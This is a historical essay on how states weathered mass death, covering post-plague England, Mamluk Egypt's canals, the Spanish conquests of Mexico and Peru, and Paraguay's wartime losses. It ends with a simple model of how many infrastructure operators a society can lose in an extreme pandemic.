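Customs duties on wool, the crown's other large source of revenue, were in trouble for reasons that predated the plague. According to British History Online's *The estate of merchants, 1336-1365* (1918), the small group of English financiers who supplied the king was nearly exhausted by the spring of 1348. The merchant syndicate that collected the customs for him failed in 1349. The epidemic probably hastened its end, but the plague's damage to royal finance is hard to separate from the damage already done by ten years of war.

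Parliament stopped for longer than any other institution. Edward postponed the session he had called for January 1349 because of the danger at Westminster, and no parliament met until February 1351, nearly three years after the last one. The king and his council governed without it, but Edward needed its consent for new taxes. In January 1352, Parliament granted three more years of direct taxation, which had already run for eight years without a break. According to British History Online's *Edward III* (2005), Edward in return accepted a narrow legal definition of treason and agreed not to impose new military service without Parliament's consent. Historians have usually credited these concessions to a new spirit of cooperation after the plague, but the edition cautions that the bargaining may have been as hard as ever.

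The war with France had already paused under a truce that followed Edward's capture of Calais in 1347. Both sides renewed the truce during the epidemic but kept it poorly. In January 1352 men from the Calais garrison seized the nearby town of Guînes. Full-scale war resumed in 1355, and a year later an English army captured the French king at Poitiers. England raised that army seven years after losing nearly half its people, but it was fighting a kingdom that had suffered the same disease.

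### The labour laws

The council's most ambitious response was the Ordinance of Labourers, a wage law issued on 18 June 1349, while the plague was still spreading and the harvest was approaching. The parliament of February 1351 made the rules more precise in the Statute of Labourers. It opened the statute by blaming "the malice of servants" who would not work without excessive wages, as quoted in Fordham University's *Statute of Laborers, 1351*. The laws set pay at the 1346 level, according to University of Missouri–St. Louis' *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*. The ordinance also controlled food prices and banned giving alms to beggars who could work.

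Bailey divides the rules for workers into four clauses and has counted cases under each in surviving court records.

| Clause | Requirement | Cases in court |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Nobody could take more than the pay customary before the plague | 72 percent of cases in the Cheshire county court, 1356–59 |
| Movement | Workers could not leave home for other work if there was work where they lived, especially at harvest | 22 percent of the same Cheshire cases |
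| Contracts | Employers were to hire openly and by the year, and servants had to serve their full term | Private suits under the labour laws in one term of Common Pleas rose from 61 in 1355 to 272 in 1365 |
| Compulsory service | Able-bodied people without work had to accept it | Very few |

A new kind of official, the justice of labourers, enforced the labour laws and held sessions four times a year in each county. The crown appointed 671 of them in the first decade. In the 1360s their duties passed to the justices of the peace, local landowners who also dealt with crime. Because the government had almost no paid staff in the countryside, both kinds of justice relied on unpaid constables and juries of local people, who had to report their neighbours. Offenders faced fines, the stocks or prison.

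The crown gave these people a reason to cooperate by letting communities put the fines towards their taxes. On one visit to Colchester in 1352, the justices raised more than £84. Bailey credits this incentive with most of the law's early success, which lasted roughly the first half of the 1350s. The crown withdrew the incentive later in the decade, and enforcement weakened about the same time. The plague of 1361–62 then made labour even scarcer.

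By the early 1370s, wages were more than 50 percent higher than in the early 1340s. A thatcher and his mate together earned 5.7 pence a day, up from 3.5. The archbishop of Canterbury capped priests' pay in 1350, but his repeat of the order in 1362 was a token gesture. Palmer judges the labour laws effective in the short run, which fits Bailey's account of the early 1350s. Van Buskirk's stronger claim, that the state largely succeeded in controlling wages and prices for the rest of the economic crisis, is very doubtful given how much wages rose.

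Employers were half-hearted about enforcing the new law, even though landlords relied on hired workers and could prosecute them in their own manor courts. Bailey looked for public prosecutions under the law on thirteen manors, also counting the sessions that had none. He found hardly any in the 1,445 surviving sessions from five manors, and none at seven of the other eight. The eighth, Brandon, a small market town in Suffolk, fined 13 people in half a century for leaving during the harvest, 11 of them on one occasion. In Colchester, whose courts eagerly pursued dishonest brewers and rowdy taverns, he found five labour cases in twelve years of records.

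Many lords had accepted the new labour market and were paying illegal wages themselves. The upper classes were also divided over how far the state should direct ordinary people's lives. In 1363 Parliament passed a law on what carters, ploughmen and other humble people could wear and eat. No court is known to have enforced it, and two years later Parliament asked the king to repeal it.

English state capacity in the 1360s was therefore uneven. The crown could collect a familiar tax that villages already knew how to divide among themselves, but it could not hold down wages agreed in millions of private bargains, because in most of them neither side wanted to report the other.

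### Whether the laws were new

Historians disagree about how far the labour laws broke with the past. They agree that the justices of labourers, compulsory service and criminal penalties for leaving a job early were new. Most have held that the central rules on pay, movement and contracts had been common in manor and town courts for decades, and that the government therefore only extended local custom to the whole country. This view goes back largely to Warren Ault's work on village by-laws.

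Bailey rejects this view because, in his reading of the court rolls, village rules to fix wages or keep workers from leaving were very rare before 1349. The lack of such cases in local courts after 1350 strengthens his argument, since courts that had long enforced these rules should have enforced them more strictly once labour became scarce. But local courts may have left these cases to the new royal justices, whose records for the period have mostly disappeared. His sample of thirteen manors is also small, and he presents the result as preliminary.

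Whether the labour rules were new affects how much of the change in the state can be attributed to the plague. If the rules were old, the council organised something that villages already did. If Bailey is right, the government claimed a new power over most people's working lives during an epidemic, and managed to use part of it for a few years.

### The revolt of 1381

The labour laws remained in place and continued to cause resentment. A third of all parliaments between 1351 and 1400 discussed them. According to Palmer, historians have long accepted that labour regulation fuelled the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 and that a poll tax set it off.

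The plague also contributed to the introduction of the poll tax. The old direct tax charged communities fixed amounts that no longer matched where people lived, and the renewed war with France was expensive and going badly. The government began taxing individuals, at four pence a head in 1377 and an average of twelve by the winter of 1380–81. Between those two taxes, the number of people on the tax rolls fell by about a third. Villages had hidden the missing people, often unmarried women and other dependants, and hardly any of them had died. The government sent commissioners to find them.

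Rebellion began in Essex in late May 1381 and spread to Kent and East Anglia. The rebels burned manorial and tax records, attacked justices and lawyers, and entered London in June, where they beheaded the chancellor and the treasurer. They asked the fourteen-year-old Richard II to abolish serfdom and to ensure that people worked only under contracts they had freely made, which was nearly the opposite of what the Statute of Labourers required. Richard agreed, then withdrew his promises once his forces regained control. The government survived, but it abandoned the poll tax for more than a century, and serfdom faded over the following generations without any law abolishing it.

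### Why the state held

England's government could keep functioning largely because the plague left fields, mills, churches and courtrooms intact. Analysts at the American research institute RAND later used the Black Death as a guide to nuclear war, but the lack of physical destruction is one reason to be careful with that comparison. England had also been overcrowded in 1348. Many people had too little land and too little work, so many survivors were eager to take over the farms of the dead. Palmer notes that land did not stand vacant even in the 1350s, and that economic historians see no economic crisis before the 1370s.

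Vacant offices also attracted candidates, because a parish came with an income and a post in the royal administration came with fees and influence. Enough clergy and lawyers had the basic skills, Latin and a knowledge of procedure, for the government to find replacements with some of the training they needed.

Most households could also feed themselves. Bailey estimates that hired work made up only about a third of productive labour, and families presumably did most of the rest on their own holdings. Harvests were poor and food was expensive for several years, but a village that lost half its people did not depend on distant power stations or lorry drivers for its food. London needed food from outside, but it came from farms that carts and boats could reach.

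No foreign power was ready to take over England, either. France had the plague too, and King David II of Scotland had been Edward's prisoner since 1346. According to Knighton, the Scots believed the plague was God's judgement on the English and gathered an army near Selkirk to invade, but the disease broke out among them and killed thousands. Knighton wrote decades later, and his numbers are unreliable.

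Finally, Edward's government had much less to keep running than a modern one. It tried to keep order, judge disputes, defend the coast and raise money for war. It provided no schools, pensions or hospitals for the general population, and it made no coordinated attempt to control the disease. Palmer warns against understating its reach, since the royal legal system may have affected more than 30 percent of families even before 1348. But families could wait for a judgment over land if Common Pleas closed for a term, and their water supply did not depend on the court.

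### How far the records can be trusted

Van Buskirk cites the abundance of tax receipts, court cases and parish records from the plague years as proof of continuity. These records are good evidence that the offices that produced them survived, but much weaker evidence about places where the steward, the clerk and most of the jurors died in the same month. Bailey had to choose manors with good runs of court rolls, and those are likely to be the manors that had the least trouble.

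A gap in the records does not prove that an office collapsed, because damp, fire and careless owners have since destroyed many rolls. Few records of the justices' sessions survive, for example, although nobody doubts that the justices met. The main series of records from the central courts and the Exchequer run through the epidemic, which is strong evidence that the centre of government kept working. The evidence is weaker for the villages, where most people lived.

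### Whether a death toll can remake a government

England best supports Van Buskirk's doubt that any death toll alone would remake government. After losing nearly half its population, it still had the same king, courts and property law. The serious challenge to the established order came from organised rebels in 1381, which also fits his argument.

Palmer argues instead that the government transformed itself while trying to preserve the old society. Before the plague, it mostly settled disputes people brought to it. Afterwards, it took responsibility for directing the whole of society, from shepherds to doctors, with harsher penalties and through local men who now acted on the state's authority. This change did not come from revolutionaries or invaders. Van Buskirk himself writes that the power of the state and the courts grew in response to the plague, which is hard to reconcile with the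 idea that mass death leaves government unchanged.

He could reply that these measures were ministers' decisions rather than direct effects of the plague. That is true, but it makes his claim nearly impossible to refute, since people carry out every change in government. Palmer also concedes that his own thesis cannot be strictly proved, and other historians think the law was already evolving gradually before 1348. A related difficulty is that a disaster can help to create the rival that later exploits it. The rebels of 1381 were an organised force, but their grievances included a labour law and a tax that the government would probably not have introduced without the plague.

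The English case supports only the narrower conclusion that a government can survive losing about half its people when its buildings are intact, people want its vacant posts, its subjects can feed themselves and its enemies are also dying. Egypt suffered from the same disease and its government fared much worse, so the death toll alone did not determine how well a government held up.

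## Where mass death did weaken or end states

The plague killed a similar share of people in Egypt as in England, but Egypt's government could not maintain the canals on which its harvests depended. In sixteenth-century Mexico and Peru, epidemics helped Spanish invaders overthrow two empires. Paraguay's government fought its neighbours from 1864 to 1870, until foreign armies replaced it. Estimates of the country's population loss in the war range from less than a fifth to more than two thirds.

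### Egypt's canals and dikes

Egypt's rulers from 1250 to 1517 were Mamluks, cavalrymen whom the sultan and his officers had bought as enslaved boys, trained and freed. A Mamluk officer received an *iqta*, the right to the revenue of certain villages, and used that revenue to support himself and his soldiers. A poor harvest therefore directly cut the army's pay.

Plague reached Alexandria in 1347. Chroniclers reported about 7,000 deaths a day in Cairo when the epidemic peaked around December 1348, and the sultan and his leading officers fled the city. The disease returned about every five or six years until the end of Mamluk rule. The 1430 outbreak killed some 90,000 people in Cairo alone.

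*Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch 2014) explains why these losses did so much damage in the countryside. Every autumn the Nile rose about seven metres. Canals carried the floodwater into enormous basins, and earth dikes held it there for 40 to 50 days while it soaked the soil and left fertile silt. Farmers then drained the remaining water back into the river and sowed their winter crop.

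Each annual flood also damaged the system. It left 0.5 to 1.5 metres of silt in the canals, and workers had to cut the dikes open to let water in and out. Every spring, gangs dredged the canals with ox-drawn scrapers and closed the cuts with mud and straw. According to one medieval source, work on a single large dike took a hundred men and fifty oxen five months. Villages maintained their own ditches, while provincial officials ran the *sultani* system, the larger network that joined villages to one another and to the Nile.

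Fifteenth-century writers put the workforce of the sultani system at 120,000 labourers a year. Such a round medieval figure may be unreliable, but it falls within the range reported by officials in the nineteenth century, when much of the old system still worked in the same way. They recorded between about 91,000 and 165,000 men working for 100 to 150 days.

The amount of maintenance needed did not fall with the population, because the Nile left as much silt in the canals after the plague as before it. If the work took 120,000 men 120 days each, half as many men would need 240 days each, which would leave them little time for their own fields.

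A government could in principle have drafted a larger share of the survivors. Suppose rural Egypt had four million people before the plague, a quarter of them men of working age. The sultani system would have needed 12 percent of those men before the plague and 20 percent after a loss of 40 percent, a heavy but not impossible burden. The real burden was heavier because the village ditches needed labour too. Still, on these figures, the shortage of workers seems to have made decay likely but not inevitable.

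The landholders' conduct made it much more likely. Borsch writes that they raised rents, forced peasants to do work that had once earned wages, and kept taxes meant for irrigation. An officer could not leave his iqta to his sons, so he had little reason to pay for a dike that would benefit whoever held the villages after him. *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2007), a review of Borsch's earlier book of that name, summarises his argument that Egypt's centralised, urban landholding system could not adapt to depopulation, while England's local and rural one recovered. English lords had to compete for scarce workers, but Mamluk officers, most of whom lived in Cairo, could use the army to extract more from the remaining peasants.

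Once the irrigation system began to decay, the damage tended to spread. Basins lay in chains of up to eight, so the failure of one dike could bring down the rest. Decades could pass before a whole section collapsed, and each collapse made the next repair more expensive. Silted canals kept water out of the basins, and weak dikes let it escape before the soil was wet enough. A flood of 17 to 18 cubits on the Egyptian flood gauge had traditionally been ideal, while 19 or 20 threatened to drown fields and villages. In the early fifteenth century, the encyclopedist al-Qalqashandi reported that even floods of 19 or 20 cubits left much of the land too dry. In 1432 a single flood ruined crops in some districts and failed to water others.

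### Lost revenue and lost power

Borsch estimates that Egypt's farm output fell by half between 1315, when a detailed land survey was made, and 1400. By these estimates, output was 42 percent of its 1315 level in 1517 and 36 percent in 1528, then recovered to 45 percent by 1597.

These estimates come from different kinds of records, and nothing between 1315 and 1400 shows when the fall began. Borsch extrapolated the figure for 1400 from treasury receipts, which would have fallen if officials had become worse at collecting revenue, even with farm output unchanged. This is the circularity Lindvall and Teorell warned about. The early fifteenth century also brought civil war, a famine after a low Nile, and an invasion of Syria by the Central Asian conqueror Timur. The chronicler al-Maqrizi, a former market inspector and Borsch's most important witness, blamed much of the crisis of those years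 on the sale of offices, high rents and bad copper money.

The number of rural deaths is uncertain too. Michael Dols, who wrote the standard history of the plague in the Middle East, estimated that all of Egypt lost about a third of its people. The Egyptian historian Imad Abu Ghazi puts the rural loss between 1347 and 1517 at more than 40 percent. Borsch supports the higher figure by scaling Cairo's curve of daily deaths to the few surviving figures for provincial towns. He estimates 4,652 deaths in one Delta town in 1407, close to the 4,400 that a chronicler reported, although he grants that the match could be a coincidence.

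Much of the fall in output reflects the smaller population. If output fell by 58 percent and the population by 40 percent, output per person fell by 30 percent. If the population instead fell by half, output per person fell by only 16 percent. Either result is much worse than England's, where output per person rose after the plague. The decay of the irrigation system is a plausible reason for the difference.

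The loss of revenue weakened the sultans' army. An iqta that yielded less could support fewer soldiers. Plague also killed newly imported recruits at an especially high rate, according to the historian David Ayalon, so the sultans had to keep buying replacements out of a smaller income. They raised money quickly by selling state land and taking over the pepper trade, but many buyers put the land into religious endowments, which reduced what later sultans could collect.

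Yet the Mamluks stayed in power for almost 170 years after the plague arrived. They made Cyprus a tributary in 1426 and fought the Ottoman Empire to a draw between 1485 and 1491. Their rule ended only when an Ottoman army with better guns defeated them in Syria in 1516 and outside Cairo in January 1517. Plague may have contributed by leaving them too poor to modernise their army, but it had also killed many of the Ottomans' subjects.

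Egypt's government lost the capacity to maintain its most important public works long before its rulers lost power. A peasant whose irrigation basin had been dry for three years might reasonably have doubted that he was getting anything for his rent. But the government's cavalry could still defeat any peasants or Bedouin who challenged it, so it would be misleading to say that the state had collapsed.

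### How the Aztec and Inca rulers fell

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that took tribute from several hundred others and mostly left their rulers in place. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519 with about 500 men. He won the support of Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Aztecs, then entered Tenochtitlan in November and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In June 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards lost hundreds of men as they fled.

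Smallpox had arrived that spring with a second Spanish expedition, and it reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn, after the Spaniards had gone. It killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, about 80 days into his reign. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, needed to secure the loyalty of the subject cities just as Cortés was offering them an alternative. Smallpox also killed rulers in cities allied with the Spaniards, and Cortés wrote that their people asked him to choose successors. A quarrel over the throne had already divided Texcoco, the empire's second city, and one faction joined Cortés.

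By May 1521 Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of native allies. They cut off Tenochtitlan's food and fresh water, and Cuauhtémoc surrendered in August. Historians dispute how much the epidemic mattered. Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that later writers had greatly exaggerated it. Robert McCaa, a historian of population, compared the Spanish accounts with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and concluded in 1995 that it had been a catastrophe. The disease also struck Cortés's allies, so it is not clear that it gave him a military advantage. It probably helped him most by killing native rulers when he could influence who replaced them.

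In Peru the dispute over the throne came before the invasion. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died of a sudden illness in the 1520s, and the heir he had apparently chosen died at about the same time. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war that Atahualpa won in 1532. That November, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa in an ambush at the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom for Atahualpa and had him executed in 1533. Peoples the Incas had conquered a few generations earlier, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, gave the Spaniards soldiers, porters and food.

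Many historians believe that Huayna Capac died of smallpox that had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards. McCaa and two colleagues questioned this in 2004 because the accounts of his illness were written late and contradict one another. If they are right, nobody can say whether an epidemic had spread through the empire before Pizarro arrived. Disease might have contributed to the fall of the Incas mainly by killing two men at a bad time, rather than through mass death.

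Both empires had a single ruler whom an invader could seize, but the Mapuche of southern Chile did not. Epidemics struck them in the 1550s and 1560s, but after an uprising in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of most of their territory and stayed independent for more than two centuries.

### Governing a shrinking population

The Spaniards removed the emperors but kept much of the government below them. In Mexico they collected tribute through the existing native states and their lords. From the 1530s, colonial officials organised these communities under town councils, or *cabildos*. Each had a native governor, magistrates and councillors, who often came from the old ruling families. The councils collected tribute, drafted workers and judged minor crimes. Many kept records in Nahuatl, written in the Roman alphabet. Minutes of Tlaxcala's council survive from 1545 to 1627.

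By common estimates, the native population of Mexico and Peru fell by 80 to 90 percent in the century after the conquest. Local councils and colonial officials kept governing throughout. When villages became too small to support a church and a council, officials moved the survivors into larger settlements. In the 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, forced more than a million people into new towns. He also reorganised an Inca system of labour service to send about 13,500 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia.

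Such orders became harder to carry out as people died. A town usually owed tribute for the number of households in its last official count, so the survivors paid for the dead until the next count. Native lords who could not find enough men for the mines paid silver instead, and by the end of the seventeenth century the draft supplied only about 4,000 men a year. People also escaped tribute by leaving their home villages. Charles Gibson's 1964 history of the Aztecs under Spanish rule describes native town governments that were vigorous in the sixteenth century but later lost much of their wealth and authority.

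Colonial revenue held up better than the population because the crown took a share of the silver. Potosí's output peaked in the early 1590s, after decades of depopulation, because a new refining process using mercury had made poorer ores worth mining. A silver mine needs far fewer workers than a land tax needs farmers. Even so, the historian Woodrow Borah argued in 1951 that the loss of native labour caused a century of economic depression in Mexico, although later scholars have disputed how deep it was.

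The pace of the decline also matters. A population that falls by 80 to 90 percent over a century shrinks by an average of about 1.6 to 2.3 percent a year, while England's fell by nearly half in three years. But Mexico's decline was uneven. Epidemics such as those of 1545–48 and 1576–80 each killed vast numbers within a few years, so the councils had to cope with sudden losses as well as slow ones.

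Mexico and Peru also had the support of a functioning state. Spain sent viceroys, judges, soldiers and settlers, and traders brought enslaved Africans to replace some of the missing workers. The two cases are good evidence that local offices can survive enormous losses when an outside power supplies the senior officials, but they provide much less evidence about what a state could do alone.

### How uncertain the American figures are

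Nobody counted the people of Mexico before the conquest. In the 1960s, Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had about 25 million people in 1518, largely from lists of the tribute that towns had paid to the Aztecs. They had to guess how much each household paid, how many people lived in it, and how many people the lists left out. Ángel Rosenblat, relying mostly on Spanish reports, estimated about 4.5 million for the whole of Mexico and a far smaller decline. The historian David Henige argued in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998) that the evidence cannot support any precise figure.

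Tribute counts make the later numbers somewhat firmer, and Cook and Borah put the native population of central Mexico at roughly a million around 1605. That is a loss of 96 percent if the original population was 25 million, 90 percent if it was 10 million, and 80 percent if it was 5 million. Even the smallest of these losses is proportionally much larger than that of the Black Death, as long as the later count is about right.

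Peru's figures have the same weakness. Noble David Cook's *Demographic Collapse* (1981), still the standard study, estimates that the population fell by 93 percent, from about 9 million in 1520 to about 600,000 in 1620. Cook thought the original population could have been anywhere between 4 and 15 million.

### How many people Paraguay lost

Paraguay's government contributed heavily to the deaths there. When Francisco Solano López became president in 1862, the government owned most of the land and faced little organised opposition. He went to war with Brazil in late 1864 and with Argentina the next year, and Uruguay joined those two countries in the Triple Alliance. His government conscripted nearly every man it could find, and eventually boys. It moved whole districts out of the allies' path and checked how much food farmers had planted, so that it could feed the army. A government less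 able to do this would probably have had to surrender years earlier, and fewer people would have died.

Battle killed many Paraguayans, but cholera, smallpox and hunger probably killed more. Estimates of the total vary widely. The historian Vera Blinn Reber argued in 1988 that Paraguay could not have lost more than about 18 percent of its population. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast at first thought the loss was at least 30 percent, but raised their estimate to between 60 and 69 percent after obtaining a census from 1870.

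In *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, Whigham and Potthast (1999) started from the 1846 census, added people for parishes with missing records, and projected the total forward at the growth rates of earlier decades. This gave an estimate of 420,000 to 450,000 people in Paraguay in 1864. The 1870 census listed 116,351, to which they added 25,000 to 50,000 for places that had sent no figures.

Reber (2002), in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, disputed both the prewar and postwar population figures in the calculation. She put the 1864 population at between about 292,000 and 370,000, and found that only thirty of ninety-five districts had complete figures for 1870. The missing districts had held most of the population before the war, and refugees might have fled to some of them. She also doubted that such a depopulated country would have had officials able to hold a census.

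*Refining the Numbers* (Whigham and Potthast 2002) replies convincingly on the officials and the map. Local men appointed by the new provisional government compiled the returns, and the surviving pages are in many different people's handwriting. Most of the blank area on Reber's map was forest. Three quarters of Paraguayans lived in the central region, and there are figures for most of that region. Officials might still have missed many people, especially small children.

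Reber's other objection, about population growth, is harder to answer. An official revision of the 1886 census put the population at 329,645, which would require growth of about 4.4 percent a year from Whigham and Potthast's highest figure for 1870. Paraguay had little immigration, and births alone could hardly have produced that growth. The revised total was 37 percent above the original count, and Whigham and Potthast suspect that the government inflated it to attract foreign investors. The original count would require growth of only 2.3 percent a year. But the 1899 census counted 490,719 people, which is hard to reconcile with so low a figure for 1886.

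Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations About "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, preferred a count of 221,079 people reported for January 1873, when conditions were calmer. That count implies a loss of about half when compared with Whigham and Potthast's own figures for 1864. Whigham and Potthast found no trace of this census in the newspapers of the time and regard the number as third-hand, but it fits the later censuses better than theirs does. A loss of around half seems most reasonable, though the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. None of these figures measures deaths alone, since some of the missing people were prisoners or refugees abroad.

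The loss of men is much more certain. Among people the 1870 census classed as neither children nor elderly, women outnumbered men by about four to one. A French traveller who visited the village of Ybytymí in 1872 reported that the district chief was the only man there.

### How Paraguay survived occupation

The allies took the capital, Asunción, in January 1869 and set up a provisional government that August, while López was still fighting in the north-east. Brazil's foreign minister, José Maria da Silva Paranhos, guided its creation, but *Silva Paranhos and the Origins of Paraguay Post-Lopez (1869)* calls the results "no better than tentative" because many Paraguayans remained loyal to López. Brazilian soldiers killed López in March 1870, and Paraguay adopted a new constitution that November.

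The new government had very little capacity, but administration had not completely broken down. In September 1870, within months of the war's end, the government ordered district chiefs and justices of the peace to report how many people lived in their districts and what they had planted. Most answered, although some sent figures for crops but none for people, possibly because they could barely write or had no paper. However, a request for information is much easier to obey than a demand for taxes. To raise money, the government borrowed in London in the early 1870s and later sold huge areas of public land to speculators.

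Paraguay kept its independence mainly because neither Brazil nor Argentina would let the other take it. The allies had promised to respect that independence in their treaty of 1865, but they could easily have broken the promise. Brazil had long feared Argentine control of Paraguay, as New World Encyclopedia's *War of the Triple Alliance* notes, and had favoured a regional balance of power. It made a separate peace in 1872 and kept troops in Paraguay until 1876. The last Argentine troops left in 1878. Both neighbours took land that Paraguay had claimed, but Argentina gave up much of its claim to the Gran Chaco, the plain west of the Paraguay River, under pressure from Brazil and the United States, according to Omniatlas' *South America 1876*. US President Rutherford B. Hayes awarded the main disputed part to Paraguay in 1878.

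A weakened state can therefore survive even when it has a rival for power. Paraguay had two, Brazil and Argentina, and each had reasons to preserve it as a buffer against the other. Paraguay remained a legal state with a much smaller administration, but its old leadership was gone.

### Whether deaths alone have ended a state

The table compares the cases on the five variables.

| Variable | Egypt, 1347–1517 | Mexico and Peru, from 1520 | Paraguay, 1864–70 |
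|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population lost | About a third to a half | Unknown at the conquest; 80 to 90 percent over the following century | Disputed; probably about half |
| Speed | Sudden at first, then repeated outbreaks | Months at the conquest, then a century of epidemics | About five years |
| Who died | All groups, including the labourers and recruits the state most needed | Several rulers and heirs, then native people of all ranks | Men of fighting age above all |
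| What was destroyed | Nothing at first, then canals and dikes | Tenochtitlan during the siege; less elsewhere | Farms, herds and much of the capital's property |
| Rival for power | None strong enough until 1516 | Spaniards with large native armies | Brazil and Argentina, each restraining the other |

Losing population can also lead to losing capital. The *Introduction* to *Disasters and History*, a survey of past disasters, classes the Black Death among the shocks that leave capital untouched, but in Egypt the plague eventually ruined capital too, because too few people were left to repair the dikes. Modern systems that need a minimum crew have a similar weakness.

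Deaths alone did not end any of these states. Ottoman soldiers ended Mamluk rule, Spaniards and their allies overthrew the Aztecs and Incas, and Paraguay still exists. It is hard to find a well-documented state that ran out of people to govern it.

The Mandan, farmers and traders on the upper Missouri River, came closer than any of them to being ended by deaths alone. Smallpox reached their two villages in 1837 and killed about nine in ten of some 1,600 people within months, without any invasion. The survivors, fewer than 150, joined the neighbouring Hidatsa and kept their language and identity but no longer lived as an independent people. They had never had a state in the usual sense, and fear of Sioux raids gave them another reason to join the Hidatsa. A small society without a written record could easily have ended the same way without historians knowing, so the lack of known examples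 is weaker evidence than it seems that societies survive such losses.

The grain supply of Constantinople, the capital of the Eastern Roman Empire, helps to separate the effects of disease from those of conquest. The city depended on grain from Egypt. *Lessons from the past, policies for the future* (Haldon, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that shipments fell after plague broke out in the early 540s but returned to their old level within five years. When the Persians conquered Egypt several decades later, the shipments stopped altogether. The empire also kept collecting taxes and fighting wars through the epidemic. But the paper describes the number of deaths as completely uncertain, and if it was low, the recovery is weaker evidence that a state can survive mass death.

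Tlaxcala suffered the same smallpox epidemic in 1520 as Tenochtitlan. One of its leading lords died, but Tlaxcala was on the winning side, and its nobles kept much of their power and continued to run its government under the Spanish crown. Tenochtitlan's rulers therefore lost power much more because of defeat than because of disease.

These comparisons support Van Buskirk's view that organised rivals, rather than death tolls, usually decide who rules. They cannot show how much smallpox contributed to the Aztec defeat, because the epidemic also affected the invasion by killing an emperor and giving Cortés a say in who ruled his allies.

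## The workers who keep power, water and food going

Egypt's canals needed about as many labourers after the plague as before it, and modern power grids and waterworks also need a minimum crew. Modern city dwellers are less able than medieval villagers to wait for repairs, because they buy nearly all their food and depend on others to treat and pump their water.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) write in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, that people can survive about three days without water and between three weeks and three months without food. They also write that many parts of the United States lack the natural resources to support their populations without industrial food and water distribution. A government therefore has very little time to restore these services.

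Researchers who study extreme pandemics use the term "vital workers" for the smallest group of people who must work outside the home to keep food, water, power and public order from failing. They include control-room operators, water technicians, lorry drivers, farm workers and police officers.

### How absent operators can stop a ministry

The services that vital workers run depend on one another. In an example from Patel and colleagues, American farmers need fertiliser to grow enough food, fertiliser plants need electricity, and power stations need fuel. Fuel companies need vehicles and pipelines, which need telecommunications to coordinate them and police to prevent robbery. These dependencies form a loop, since telephone exchanges need electricity and police officers need food.

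An outbreak in a single control room could lead to a power failure. Electricity operators have to match supply to demand from minute to minute, and they work close together. One infection can force a company to quarantine a whole shift, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, an Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) study by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues. A company without a plan could therefore run out of these operators in a few weeks.

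Suppose this happens in Marenia. Two of the grid's three shifts are in quarantine, and the third has worked twelve-hour days for two weeks. A tired operator misses a fault, and the capital loses power. The telephone masts switch to batteries, which run down by evening. The interior ministry has a generator and enough diesel for three days. The city's fuel depot is full, but its pumps are electric and half its drivers are at home, so the generator stops on the fourth day. The interior minister wants police to guard the food warehouses, but she can't reach the provincial commanders, and the payroll office can't pay their officers. The government has broken down, at least for now, although very few of its officials have died.

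Each of these dependencies has some backup. Many real ministries have radios and priority fuel contracts, and a neighbouring grid could lend operators. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, mobile networks failed over the following hours as their batteries drained, but engineers restored nearly all of the power by the next morning and both governments kept working. The blackout confirmed that power and telecommunications depend on each other, but it did not test what happens when the engineers are missing too.

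### How many operators a site can lose

Suppose a Marenian power station has 20 trained operators and needs any 8 of them to run. If each operator is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least 8 are available is:

P(site runs) = sum, for k from 8 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators from 20. The chance that ten such sites all run is the chance for one site raised to the tenth power. The last two columns of the table drop the assumption of independence. In those columns, each site's operators are divided into four crews of five, and each crew is either available or absent as a whole, so a site needs two crews.

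| Chance that an operator is available | One site runs | All ten sites run | One site runs, with crews absent together | All ten run, with crews absent together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 92 percent | 42 percent |
| 50 percent | 87 percent | 24 percent | 69 percent | 2 percent |
| 30 percent | 23 percent | About 0 | 35 percent | About 0 |

If operators are absent independently of one another, a site runs almost normally after losing 30 percent of them but usually stops after losing 70 percent. A chain of ten sites becomes unreliable at much smaller losses. A country could therefore cope well with a fairly bad epidemic but fail quickly in one that was only somewhat worse.

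Operators who share a control room or a minibus tend to fall ill together, so independence is a poor assumption for a disease. At 70 percent availability, the chance that all ten sites keep running falls from 99 to 42 percent when crews are absent together. At 30 percent availability, clustering makes a single site more likely to keep running, because it sometimes leaves two crews untouched.

The calculation also omits many steps managers could take, such as lengthening shifts, calling in retired staff, or moving operators from a town the disease has passed to one it has just reached. But operators have different skills, and a site with eight of them may still lack the one who can repair the turbine.

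Spare sites make an even larger difference. With 50 percent availability and independent absences, the chance that all ten sites run is 24 percent. If the network needs only seven of the ten, its chance of working is 97 percent. Most grids can keep running after losing some power stations, but they have few control centres, and a town often has only one waterworks.

### How many vital workers there are

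*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. Its hypothetical "Wildfire" pandemic is caused by a very lethal and contagious airborne disease. Most people could stay at home, but only while others provided food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of those workers stopped, some households would run out of supplies and have to go out. They would spread the disease, more workers would fall ill or stay away, and order would gradually break down.

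Each step is plausible, but Gopal and colleagues argue for the sequence without simulating it, and they don't say how many workers a society can lose before it fails. They list as open questions how likely workers are to risk their lives and how that would change with the death rate. Without a threshold, their claim is hard to test, because any society's survival could be explained by saying it lost too few workers.

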